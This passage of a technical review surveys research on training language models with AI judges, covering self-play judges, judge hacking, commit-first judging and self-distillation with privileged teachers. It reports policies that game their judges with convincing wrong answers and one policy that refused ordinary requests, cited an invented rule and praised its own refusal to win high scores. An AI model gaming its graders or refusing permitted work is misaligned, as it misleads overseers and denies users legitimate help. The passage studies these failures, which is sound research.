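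*J-Zero*, from KAIST in South Korea and Google DeepMind, avoids labels based on final answers. One model, the Challenger, writes tasks and earns more when the policy's responses to them score badly. The policy earns more when its responses score well. After both have trained, the judge trains on pairs whose labels depend on how the responses were produced:

- The policy's response counts as better than the Challenger's response to the same task, because only the policy has practised answering.
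- A response assembled from the policy's answers to smaller parts of the task counts as better than its direct response.

The judge sees no reference answer. It scores each response without an explanation, and the developers fit these scores to the pairs with the Bradley-Terry model. Since the labels don't depend on the judge's earlier scores, training doesn't automatically reinforce the judge's mistakes.

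The labels can still be wrong. J-Zero used Claude Opus 4.8 to compare the responses in each pair. Excluding ties, Claude preferred the policy's response to the Challenger's in 87.9% of cases in the first round, falling to about 66% later as the tasks got harder. It preferred the assembled response in only 21.1% of cases in the first round and fewer than half in each of the first three, so most of those labels were wrong at the start. From the fourth round they were usually right, and the assembled response's win rate later reached 70% to 80%. A developer could leave these pairs out until their labels are usually right, but the published comparisons either include them throughout or leave them out entirely.

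Starting from a four-billion-parameter model, the developers trained one policy with a judge that kept learning and another with a frozen judge:

| | Tasks with checkable results | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| Frozen judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| Judge trained alongside the policy | 54.4 | 20.8 |

Training with the frozen judge produced about four fifths of the improvement on checkable tasks and three fifths on open-ended ones. The policy trained this way kept pace with the other for three rounds and then stopped improving, while the other continued to improve through the tenth. The developers think the policy had improved beyond the point where the frozen judge could tell its good responses from its bad ones. The policy might also have leveled off because it had learned to exploit the judge, and we can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

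Training the judge and policy together can also spread a bias in the labels. If the policy's responses are usually longer than the Challenger's, for example, the judge can predict the labels by favouring length. The policy then writes longer responses, so length predicts the labels even better in the next set of pairs. Some evidence suggests that J-Zero avoided the worst of this. Its judge improved on RM-Bench, an outside test that includes subtle errors and misleading style, and its policy answered more questions with checkable answers correctly. But neither result shows whether the reasoning behind those correct answers was sound.

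Duo and colleagues tried a different kind of joint training, in which one model practised judging and solving in equal amounts before the usual solving stage. It averaged 79.7% in mathematics, almost the same as the model that practised judging first, but 75.0% on the other tests, compared with 78.1% for that model. They suggest that the two tasks interfered with each other. As in their main experiment, they didn't use the judge's verdicts to reward the policy, so the judge's and policy's errors couldn't reinforce each other through a feedback loop.

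Neither J-Zero nor JudgeRLVR has a judge that reads a reference solution. Adding a reference solution to joint training would give the judge a standard that doesn't shift with the policy, which should make it harder for both to drift towards wrong answers. It would also make matching answers easier, and labels based on final answers would reward the judge for doing so in every round. Each round would therefore need some pairs with the same final answer and human labels for the reasoning. The developer would also have to repeat the planted-error test during training, because a judge that passed at the start could fail later.

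## How a judge without the solution compares

Worked solutions are expensive, and many tasks have none, so developers have good reason to use a reference-free judge. Such a judge may be fairly accurate at first but become unreliable once a policy trains on its verdicts.

### A policy trained on its own verdicts

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Chenyu Zhou had Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, solve word problems from GSM8K and judge its own answers. The judge saw the question, the final answer and a short trace of the working. It was instructed to solve the problem independently and score the final answer from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as acceptance. The judge also scored the reasoning, but that score did not affect the reward.

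In each of two rounds, the policy wrote four responses to each of 128 questions. Zhou then trained it with DPO, pairing accepted responses with rejected ones. A check that was hidden from the judge and not used in training compared the policy's answers with the true ones.

Zhou also made the policy answer in a format that suppressed its usual reasoning, to keep its accuracy low and give the judge many wrong answers to accept. On the 1,319 test problems, the judge's pass rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, averaged over three runs, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

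After training, the policy's wrong answers were more convincing to the original judge, which had been frozen before training. In a sample of 128 problems, this judge accepted 65% of the untrained policy's wrong answers and 89% of the trained policy's. The wrong answers it accepted from the trained policy were shorter than before and cleanly laid out, but their arithmetic was wrong. They were real attempts at the problems, unlike the contentless strings that Zhao and colleagues studied.

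Other judges accepted many of the same errors, although the policy had never trained on their verdicts. These figures come from one of the three runs:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training | Right answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 65.1% → 90.6% | 96.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% → 83.3% | 93.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% → 76.6% | 93.1% |
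| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% → 56.8% | 65.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% → 91.8% | 96.9% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all of which must accept | 43.8% → 55.2% | 63.8% |

Llama also rejects more than a third of the right answers, which weakens the case for calling it the most reliable judge. The panel does barely better than Llama alone. Even if the panel's three members had made their mistakes independently, it would have accepted 47% of the wrong answers, because each member accepts so many.

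Training the policy on the panel's verdicts raised the panel's false-positive rate from 41% to 73%, and that of Qwen3-14B, which wasn't on the panel, from 56% to 85%. Zhou's mathematical explanation is that if every judge responds to how plausible an answer looks, an answer plausible enough to convince all of them will pass under any voting rule that treats more approvals as better.

A control run suggests that the judge was the cause. When Zhou rewarded exact matches with the true answer and left the rest of the training unchanged, the gap between pass rate and accuracy changed by less than a point, and accuracy rose by about three points.

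However, the inflation appeared in only three of five runs with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge. It was also weaker when Llama-3.1-8B was both, perhaps because Llama started out as a much stricter judge of its own answers, accepting only 13% of the wrong ones.

### Why accurate policies are less exposed

The gap between the pass rate and the accuracy depends on three quantities. Let *A* be the policy's accuracy, *F* the judge's false-positive rate and *M* its false-negative rate, which is the share of right answers it rejects. The judge accepts a share 1 − *M* of the right answers and a share *F* of the wrong ones, so

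pass rate = *A*(1 − *M*) + (1 − *A*)*F*

Subtracting *A* from both sides gives

pass rate − accuracy = (1 − *A*)*F* − *A* × *M*

Before training, Zhou's figures were *A* = 0.209, *F* = 0.651 and *M* = 0.036. The formula gives a gap of 0.515 − 0.008 = 0.507, which equals the reported pass rate of 0.716 minus the accuracy of 0.209. After training, the formula gives 0.716, and the reported gap is 0.735. They differ slightly because the judge's error rates come from one run and the reported gap is an average over three.

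Since *F* can't exceed 1, the gap can't exceed 1 − *A*. A policy that is right 90% of the time can therefore inflate the pass rate by at most ten percentage points, even if the judge accepts every wrong answer.

| Policy and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning suppressed | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning suppressed | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points |
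| Qwen3-4B with its usual reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points |
| Qwen3-4B on TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points |

The last gap is negative because the judge rejected more right answers than it accepted wrong ones. A small gap doesn't mean the judge catches errors. The policy made few mistakes with its usual reasoning, but the judge accepted 54% of them after training. The danger is greatest on problems at the limit of the policy's ability, which are the ones developers most want to train on.

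A developer can run the same check by keeping a few hundred known answers out of training and comparing the judge's pass rate on those questions with the policy's accuracy. This catches a judge that accepts wrong answers, but not one that accepts flawed reasoning behind correct answers.

### How much a stronger judge helps

In Zhou's table, larger Qwen judges accepted fewer of the errors. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* studies the effect of judge strength in more detail. Its author, Haosen Wang, used GRPO to train two small policies, of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K and paired them with eight frozen judges in 12 combinations. Each judge read the problem and the policy's solution, then answered yes or no to whether the final answer was correct, without writing any analysis. The reward was the judge's confidence in "yes".

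The table shows the results for the smaller policy, which solved 33% of the test problems before training. AUC is the chance that a judge scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of right answers at the start.

| Judge | AUC before training | Wrong answers accepted, at the start and late in training | Policy's accuracy after 150 steps |
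|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 45% → 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 27% → 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 16% → 47% | 33% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 45% → 91% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 28% → 76% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 43% → 99% | 2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 27% → 89% | 21% |

In each family, the larger judge accepted fewer wrong answers and damaged the policy less. Across all 12 combinations, judges with a higher AUC accepted fewer new errors, with a rank correlation of −0.69 (95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14). A test before training gives only a rough prediction. Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B had nearly the same AUC and false-positive rate at the start but ended between 76% and 89%.

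Even the best judge only kept the policy from getting worse, and no combination improved accuracy by more than four points at any stage. A reward for right answers raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judge probably limited that policy's improvement. The same reward raised the smaller policy's accuracy by 2.2 points, which is within the margin of error, so a better judge might not have improved that policy either. But the smaller policy solved 32% of the problems after 150 steps with the answer reward, compared with 2% when OLMo-2-1B was the judge.

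Wang wanted to learn whether the judge's own ability matters more than its lead over the policy, but 12 combinations were too few to tell, and each was run only two to four times. Claude Opus 5.5 did all the computation and wrote the manuscript under Wang's direction, which is another reason to want an independent replication. The largest judge had eight billion parameters, and none of the judges could reason before answering, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest judges now available.

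### Making the judge answer first

Zhou also tried to fix the judge by changing its prompt. Telling it to recompute the answer and to reject when uncertain helped little, and it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers in the sample of 128 problems. Zhou then required the judge, which could still see the response, to write down its own final answer before comparing it with the policy's, and counted the response as accepted only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, or about one of the roughly 90 wrong answers. A Llama-3.1-8B judge using this commit-first method had a false-positive rate of 3.5%.

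A short argument explains why the method can work. Let *s* be the judge's answer, *a* the policy's wrong answer and *a*\* the correct one. The judge accepts only if *s* = *a*. Since *a* isn't correct, *s* can't be correct either. So if the judge reaches *s* independently of the response,

P(judge accepts *a* | *a* is wrong) ≤ P(*s* ≠ *a*\*) = 1 − the judge's solving accuracy

where the accuracy is for the problems that the policy got wrong. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems when it worked without seeing the response, which puts the limit at about 7%. The actual rate was lower because two wrong answers to the same problem often differ.

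Zhou concludes that the judge could have caught the errors, but that seeing the policy's answer swayed it. That is plausible, but another possible explanation is that the judges had different amounts of room to reason. In the Gemma experiment, the judge that scored a response could write 256 tokens, while the one that solved the problem unaided could write 2,048 and had its reasoning mode switched on. Room to reason matters a lot for Qwen3-4B, which solves 93% of the problems as an unaided judge but only 21% as a policy with its reasoning suppressed. Whichever explanation is right, a developer who adopts the method should give the judge enough tokens to solve the problem.

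The method also worked as a reward. Zhou repeated the training with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the response, and the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs. This stopped the inflation, but the policy's accuracy at mathematics stayed about the same.

The limit helps little when the judge is weak. A judge that solves 20% of the problems could accept up to 80% of the wrong answers and still be within the limit. It would also reject most right answers, because they wouldn't match its own. If the judge and the policy are copies of the same model, they are especially likely to make the same mistakes, which the judge then accepts.

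In Zhou's experiments with code, Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming tasks, and hidden tests determined which ones worked. A judge then selected one program for each problem. Choosing from more candidates has an effect like training, because the candidates are more likely to include a faulty program that the judge accepts. When Qwen3-1.7B judged its own programs and the number of candidates rose from one to 16, the gap between the judge's pass rate and the share of selected programs that worked grew from 0.20 to 0.588. The share that worked rose from 27% to 29%.

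| Judge | Gap with 16 candidates, scoring the program directly | Gap with 16 candidates, committing to a solution first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.588 | 0.637 |
| Qwen3-4B | Not reported | 0.308 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.378 | 0.227 |
| Qwen3-14B | Not reported | 0.225 |

Committing to its own solution first made the smallest judge worse, because most of its solutions were wrong. Committing first helped the 8-billion-parameter judge but left a sizeable gap, and the 14-billion-parameter judge did no better. For code, the judge commits to a sketch of an algorithm. Two correct programs can look different, so the judge can't simply check for a match, and the limit derived above doesn't strictly apply.

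The wording of the prompt had an even larger effect on some judges. Judging the same programs, Llama-3.1-8B had a gap of −0.106 with a strict prompt and +0.722 with a lenient one.

A judge that accepts only answers that match its own also ignores the reasoning chain, so it doesn't reward good reasoning. Its reward is *m*(*a*, *s*), the answer-only reward with the judge's answer *s* in place of the reference answer *a*\*. The method is therefore a substitute for a missing reference answer.

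*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar method, in which the judge first solves the question and then receives its own solution as a reference. Without this reference, all 11 judges accepted too many answers. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the share of answers that Mistral Large 2 called correct was 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. Judges often accepted a wrong answer even to a question they had answered correctly themselves, which fits Zhou's idea that a visible answer sways the judge. On MMLU-Pro, using its own solution improved a judge's verdicts only if the judge could solve more than about half the questions. Lin and colleagues also told their judges to consider only the final answer.

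### What a reference adds to the judge's accuracy

Lin and colleagues trace reference-guided judging to Zheng and colleagues' 2023 study, which introduced MT-Bench, a set of test questions for conversation. Strong models now judge very well this way when a question has a known answer. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a benchmark of exam questions, GPT-5 saw the correct answers and agreed with a rule-based grader on 99.31% of 70,431 responses. But the rules could extract an answer from only 74% of the responses, so the comparison excludes those that were hardest to read.

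A reference has less to offer when many responses could be good. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, had 11 open models choose between two responses to a request, using five collections with human verdicts. GPT-4o wrote the outside references. The table gives the average accuracy for several prompts:

| Prompt | Reference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
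| Plain comparison | None | 72.3% |
| Shi and colleagues' prompt without a reference | None | 73.7% |
| Little guidance on using the reference | The judge's own response | 73.3% |
| Little guidance on using the reference | GPT-4o's response | 74.0% |
| Detailed guidance on using the reference | GPT-4o's response | 79.1% |

Replacing the judge's own response with GPT-4o's added less than a point when the brief prompt stayed the same. Keeping GPT-4o's response and changing the instructions added five points. Under the better prompt, the judge had to check facts against the reference, compare how closely each response matched it, and mark down material that went beyond it. Developers who add a reference without explaining how to use it may therefore see little improvement.

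Weaker judges gained the most from seeing the reference. Llama-3-8B went from 72.3% with Shi and colleagues' reference-free prompt to 77.5% with the reference, while Llama-3.1-70B went from 85.6% to 85.9%. Qwen2.5-14B did slightly worse with the reference. The references were GPT-4o's responses, which probably contained little that the stronger judges couldn't work out without them. Shi and colleagues also found that human-edited references helped even frontier models on a set of deliberately misleading comparisons.

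### What a reference adds to self-improvement

Shi and colleagues then trained two models on their own verdicts, as Zhou did, but used general requests instead of mathematics problems. Both models first learned to reproduce DeepSeek-V3's responses to 60,000 requests. Each model then wrote five new responses per request, compared every pair and trained with DPO on the best and worst. Shi and colleagues ran this experiment both with and without showing the judge DeepSeek-V3's response.

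AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure the results by having a strong language model compare the policy's responses with GPT-4's:

| Policy | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After learning from DeepSeek-V3's responses | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Then trained on its own verdicts without references | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
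| Then trained on its own verdicts with references | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |

Letting the judge see the reference added an average of 5.3 points on AlpacaEval and 3.6 on Arena-Hard. The smallest gain, 2.3 points for Qwen on Arena-Hard, is within the margin of error. The versions with and without this access both started from a model that had already learned from the references, so the comparison isolates the effect of showing them to the judge.

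The judge without references produced 70% to 87% of the improvement from this second stage, much like SP3F's judge without the solution. That seems to contradict Zhou, whose policy learned nothing from its own verdicts. The results may differ because choosing the better of two fluent responses is easier than spotting a wrong sum. They may also differ because Zhou compared the answers with known solutions, whereas Shi and colleagues measured success with other language models, which might give higher scores for the same superficial features as the judge used in training.

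Style could also explain part of the advantage of using references. A judge that gives higher scores to responses resembling DeepSeek-V3's will train the policy to write like DeepSeek-V3, which scores 84.8 on AlpacaEval and 94.9 on Arena-Hard. But the gains were substantial on coding and mathematics requests, where style should matter less.

Showing the judge references from GPT-4o-mini, which is weaker than a frontier model, still raised the Llama policy's scores by 1.8 points on AlpacaEval and 16.6 on Arena-Hard. Both benchmarks test general helpfulness, so the gains shouldn't differ that much, and the size of the benefit remains uncertain.

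### When the answer is easy to check

Reference-free judging is most likely to work on tasks where checking an answer takes much less skill than finding one. *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez et al., 2025) uses two such tasks. In Countdown, the policy must combine given numbers to reach a target, and the judge only has to do the arithmetic. In symbolic integration, the judge can differentiate the answer and compare the result with the original function.

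On Countdown, Qwen2.5-7B judged its own answers under four different prompts. The policy learned to exploit three of them. Under the fourth and most explicit prompt, it improved by about 20%, the same as with a formal verifier. Simonds and colleagues needed the verifier to find out which prompt was safe, because the judge's reward rose in all four runs.

For integration, the same model wrote its own practice problems, solved them and judged the results. It reached 43% on the 2025 qualifying exam for the MIT Integration Bee, which the researchers report as an improvement of 8%. GPT-4o scored 42%. The exam has 20 problems, so the two scores differ by less than one problem.

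A second integration experiment is stronger evidence that a judge doesn't have to be better than the policy. GPT-4o judged a version of Qwen2.5-7B that had already learned from DeepSeek's reasoning model, and training raised Qwen's exam score from 50% to 67%. GPT-4o would have done badly as a commit-first judge, because it would often have rejected a right answer for differing from its own wrong one. The commit-first method suits problems the judge can solve, but direct checking is better when the judge can verify an answer it couldn't have found.

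GSM8K problems are hard to judge without the solution because the judge has no shortcut for checking the answer. In one problem, for example, the judge has to redo the arithmetic to find out whether Randy, Peter and Quincy drew 41 pictures altogether or 31.

Simonds and colleagues showed the judge only what the policy wrote inside its answer tags, so that persuasive commentary couldn't influence the verdict. The judge never saw the reasoning chain, so even in this favourable case the reward was for right answers rather than reasoning.

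### Judges that reason, and tasks with no single solution

A judge that writes out its reasoning before each verdict might be harder to fool. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using general requests, most of which have no single right answer. They treated the verdicts of gpt-oss-120b, a large open model, as the standard. Smaller Qwen3 judges learned to predict its 0-to-9 scores, some directly and others after reasoning as the large model did. The researchers then used the small judges to train policies and had gpt-oss-120b score the results.

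Every policy eventually got nearly the highest possible reward from its own judge. With the judges that scored directly, the large model's scores rose at first and then fell, which is the usual sign that a policy is exploiting its judge. Larger judges only delayed the fall. With the judges that reasoned, the large model's scores kept rising.

The judges' accuracy before training didn't predict how highly the large model would rate the policies they produced. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the large model, the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8 and the four-billion-parameter judge with reasoning scored 85.9. But only the smaller judge produced a policy that the large model rated highly.

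Liu and colleagues then inspected more than 100 responses from that policy, which was built on Llama-3.1-8B. It had learned to refuse ordinary requests, cite an invented rule that forbade them and praise its own refusal, and it did this in every response they inspected. Warning the large model about this strategy in its instructions didn't help. The strategy also worked on a newer version of Arena-Hard with GPT-4.1 as the judge, where the policy beat the baseline responses about 90% of the time in creative writing and ranked above Gemini 2.5.

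The judge's reasoning had therefore led the policy to tricks that also fooled stronger judges. Checking against a reference answer would catch a policy that refuses to solve a mathematics problem, because the refusal contains no matching answer. General requests have no reference answer for a program to match, and only reading the responses revealed the problem. Liu and colleagues also gave one of the non-reasoning judges a rubric written by the large model for each request. This raised the judge's agreement from 87.8 to 89.7, but the policy still learned to exploit the judge.

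An example response might have worked better than a rubric, since a refusal looks nothing like a helpful reply, but Liu and colleagues didn't test that. An example would have a drawback in creative work, where it is only one of many good responses. A judge following Shi and colleagues' prompt would mark down a story for containing things the reference story doesn't. They found that references helped their Qwen policy less on creative tasks than on coding and mathematics, although their Llama policy still benefited considerably.

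Their experiments include no creative task on which the judge does better without a reference. But they rely on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, and Liu and colleagues' policy scored high on a version of Arena-Hard while refusing users' requests. Human readers would have to compare the two sets of responses to establish whether the extra points from references reflect better writing.

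## What the policy learns from a judge that knows the solution

A judge that sees the reference solution affects the policy only through its scores, and training can use those scores only to favor some of the responses the policy already writes over others. After training, the policy must answer new questions without the judge or a solution, so the judge's access to the solution helps only if it has changed how the policy responds in general.

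### The expected score

Let *q* be a question, *s* the solution that the judge sees, *o* a response and *J*(*q*, *s*, *o*) the judge's score. If π(*o* | *q*) is the probability that the policy writes *o*, training maximises

average over *q* and *s* of Σ π(*o* | *q*) × *J*(*q*, *s*, *o*), summed over all responses *o*

The policy's probabilities don't depend on *s*, so we can average the score over solutions first:

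*J̄*(*q*, *o*) = average of *J*(*q*, *s*, *o*) over the solutions that might accompany *q*

On new questions, the best the policy can do is write responses with a high average score, *J̄*. Its goal would be the same if the judge gave each response that average without seeing a solution.

Suppose that 70% of the reference solutions to problems like the coat problem raise the price first and 30% take the discount first. The judge gives a valid response 1.0 if it uses the reference solution's method and 0.4 if it uses the other one. On average, raising the price first earns 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.82, while taking the discount first earns 0.58. The policy can't tell which solution the judge has, so it learns to raise the price first every time.

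Each training question usually has one fixed solution, and the policy may train on the same question several times. It can therefore learn that taking the discount first scores well on the coat problem without learning when that method would score well on other questions. Such memorisation raises the reward only on that question. A preference carries over to new questions only if the policy can recognise, from the question or its own response, when that preference applies.

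### How much of a grader's knowledge reaches new questions

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, measured what carries over from judge to policy in 814 training runs. Their policies, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answered short factual questions or replied "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering earned more on average than "I don't know" only when the policy was right more than half the time. Each standard run trained the policy with GRPO on 750 questions from one of three collections, using each question about five times, and tested it on roughly 750 new ones.

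The graders included an answer key, the much stronger model Claude Sonnet 5.5 without reference answers, and Qwen3.5-9B both with and without them. Another grader used no labels. It accepted an answer if at least 20 of the untrained policy's 32 samples gave it, and if no answer reached 20, it rewarded only "I don't know".

Simply comparing the policy before and after training would give the graders too much credit, because a policy can learn from its own uncertainty when to abstain. Yue and Vance therefore applied a voting rule to the untrained policy, which answered each question 32 times and abstained where the fewest answers agreed. It abstained on the same share of questions as the trained policy. Yue and Vance scored both policies against the true answers, on a scale where 100 means every answer is right.

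| Grader used in training | Score on PopQA, Qwen and Llama | Points above the voting rule, all question sets (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3 and 80.7 | – |
| Answer key | 71.4 and 83.7 | −0.8 (−1.4 to −0.2) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.8 and 84.2 | +0.3 (−0.6 to +1.3) |
| Qwen3.5-9B with the reference answer | 72.6 and 85.9 | +1.0 (−0.9 to +2.8) |
| The policy's own vote | 71.2 and 82.9 | −1.4 (−2.0 to −0.9) |

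On PopQA, one of the three collections, training with the judge that saw the reference answer raised the score by 7.3 points for Qwen and 5.2 for Llama. But the untrained policy could do almost as well by voting over 32 answers. It scored 1.0 point lower than the trained policy, a gap that is compatible with no difference and is based on only four combinations of policy and question set. Training still has a practical advantage because the trained policy needs only one answer.

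Tracking individual questions gives a more direct estimate of what the graders' knowledge added. Per hundred new questions, policies trained by the judge with the reference corrected 1.9 wrong answers and got 1.1 wrong that had been right. Policies trained on their own votes, with no information about the truth from their grader, corrected 0.8 and got 1.1 wrong that had been right. Compared with those policies on the same question sets, the net gain per hundred questions was 1.2 answers for the judge with the reference, 0.8 for Sonnet and 0.4 for the answer key. These figures rely partly on Sonnet's judgments of which answers were correct, but the gains are still between 0.5 and 0.9 when correctness is based on the answer key alone.

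When a grader mistakenly accepted individual wrong answers, what the policy learned from them also didn't carry over to new questions. Yue and Vance built a grader that accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers, chosen by a calculation on the text that no policy could predict. After training, it accepted 83% to 85% of the policy's wrong answers to training questions but only 35% to 36% of those to new questions, which is the rate expected by chance. The policy began memorising accepted wrong answers when it saw a question for the second time, so showing each question once would largely prevent this.

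### Patterns that do carry over

A policy can reuse the form of an answer on any question, so the form carries over to new ones. When a grader accepted wrong answers of at least five words, the policy also gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. In a more extreme case, a smaller policy with no penalty for drifting from its starting point answered 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence, which its judge accepted. Reusing form may also explain why the convincing errors in Chenyu Zhou's self-play experiment appeared on test problems, since their brevity and clean layout suited any question.

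The policy also learns a judge's tendency to reject one kind of question. The judges without references accepted too many wrong answers at first, and their policies learned to answer nearly everything. Yue and Vance made these judges stricter by raising the probability of correctness an answer needed to be accepted. At the strictest setting, which accepted about 35% of the untrained policy's answers, Qwen3.5-9B rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic even though it gave the answer a probability of 0.96.

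Llama correctly named the capitals of twelve former states in the training set, and this judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, Llama replied "I don't know" when asked for 98% of the 187 other former-state capitals it could name before, compared with 1% of the present-day ones. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it still gave the right capital for 94% of the former states for which it had given that reply.

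To test whether so few verdicts could cause the loss, Yue and Vance copied the rejections of another strict judge, Mistral-Nemo, and changed only the verdicts on the twelve answers.

| Correct answers rejected, out of 12 | Known former-state capitals refused by Llama | By Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

They repeated the test with a more lenient grader that accepted as many answers as the answer key did. Accepting all twelve answers led Llama to abstain on 5% of the questions about former-state capitals, and rejecting all twelve led it to abstain on 90%. In both cases it abstained on only 6% to 8% of ordinary new questions, so the overall abstention rate would not have revealed the problem.

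Graders that knew the answers caused almost none of this loss. Policies trained with the answer key refused at most 2% of the former-state capitals, and those trained by Sonnet or by the judge with the reference refused none. But a judge with the reference can still cause refusals if its threshold is set too high. The published counts imply that Llama refused about 73% of these capitals when that judge was held to the same 35% acceptance rate. Much of that came from the strictness itself, since rejecting right answers at random also makes the policy stop giving many of them.

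An answer key can harm the policy in the same way if it rejects correct answers that are worded differently. On NQ-open, one of the three collections, the key rejected more than a third of the right answers because they didn't match its short reference strings. Four of six Qwen runs ended with the policy answering "I don't know" to every question.

These tasks have no reasoning chains, so they bear only indirectly on reasoning. Learning one capital doesn't help with another, but a method for calculating discounts applies to many problems. A judge that consistently penalized taking discounts from the original price might teach the policy something it could use on new problems, even though the number 90 would help only with the coat. But if a judge rejected a valid method in a dozen training solutions because the references used another one, the policy might abandon that method altogether.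 Yue and Vance didn't test either possibility.

### A teacher that grades every token

A developer can give the policy much more of the solution's content by replacing the judge with a *privileged teacher*. In on-policy self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the policy that also has the solution in its prompt. Training takes three steps:

1. The policy writes a response without seeing the solution.
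2. The teacher reads the response and, at each position, gives a probability for every possible next token.
3. The update moves the policy's probabilities towards the teacher's.

If *x* is the question, *r* the solution and *y* the response, the loss is

average over positions *t* of *D*(*P*_teacher(· | *x*, *r*, *y* before *t*), *P*_policy(· | *x*, *y* before *t*))

where *D* measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. A yes-or-no verdict on a response carries at most one bit of information. The teacher supplies a whole set of probabilities at each position, perhaps a thousand times per response.

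On the coat problem, this could correct an error where it occurs. After "The discount is 10% of", the policy might give a probability of 0.6 to the raised price of 100 and 0.4 to the original 80. A teacher with the solution might give 0.95 to 100, and the update would make the policy more likely to choose 100. But the particular solution the teacher has also affects its probabilities for choices that don't matter, such as which percentage to apply first.

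Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, argue that such preferences make the training unstable. Suppose that half the solutions raise the price first and half take the discount first, and that the teacher gives a probability of 0.9 to its own solution's first step and 0.1 to the other. The policy can't see the solution, so its best prediction is 0.5 for each. It still differs from the teacher by

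0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.53 bits

In general, when the loss is this measure of difference (the Kullback-Leibler divergence), it splits into two parts:

loss = difference from the average teacher + *I*(next token; solution | question and text so far)

The second part is the mutual information, which measures how much the teacher's prediction depends on the particular solution. A policy without access to the solution can't remove this part, but it can get closer to the teacher on a training question by memorising that question's solution.

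Yang and colleagues accept that the second part doesn't change the average update, but they worry that each update still pushes the policy towards one particular solution. Early in training, these pushes are small compared with what the policy can learn from the average teacher. Once it has learned most of that, the pushes make up more of each update, and their effects may not cancel.

Their experiments fit this account. The policy's validation accuracy peaked within 10 to 20 steps and then fell, while leaks of hidden information increased throughout the 100 steps. In one response, the policy wrote that the reference solution contradicted its calculation, although its prompt contained no reference solution.

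The theorem doesn't explain that phrase well. Every teacher has a reference solution in its prompt, so every teacher may give some probability to the words "the reference solution", whatever the solution contains. The phrase would then come from the average teacher, which the theory treats as the ideal target. The fall in accuracy may also have other causes. In the main comparison, self-distillation followed its original implementation and used a learning rate ten times that of the reinforcement learning runs.

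The remedy that Yang and colleagues propose, called RLSD, uses the teacher only to set the size of each token's update. Correctness of the final answer decides whether the whole response becomes more or less likely. With an advantage of *A*, the advantage for token *t* is

*A*ₜ = *A* × clip(*w*ₜ, 0.8, 1.2)

where *w*ₜ is the teacher's probability for the token divided by the policy's when *A* is positive, and the inverse when *A* is negative. The clip keeps *w*ₜ between 0.8 and 1.2. If the teacher gives a token 0.9 and the policy gives it 0.5, the ratio is 1.8 and the clip reduces it to 1.2. RLSD phases this weighting out over the first 50 steps.

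On five tests of reasoning about images, RLSD averaged 56.2%, compared with 53.9% for GRPO, 52.5% for self-distillation and 51.5% for the model before training. Like other methods that reward the final answer, RLSD would reinforce every token of the flawed coat solution that ends in 90. The teacher could reduce the credit for the false step by at most a fifth. It might instead increase that credit, because RLSD shows the teacher only the final answer, and a discount of 10 euros leads to 90.

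### Whether the solution does the teaching

A policy can also improve under a privileged teacher for reasons unrelated to the solution. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, examined this with Qwen3 models of three sizes. They first tested what the teacher could do with a worked solution. The hard problems in this table are ones that the model had failed in all 12 earlier attempts:

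| Model size | Hard problems solved, without and with the solution | Recovery after an error, without and with the solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 2.9% → 40.5% | 48.5% → 74.5% |
| 4 billion | 1.1% → 64.2% | 66.0% → 88.5% |
| 8 billion | 0.0% → 58.6% | 63.0% → 88.5% |

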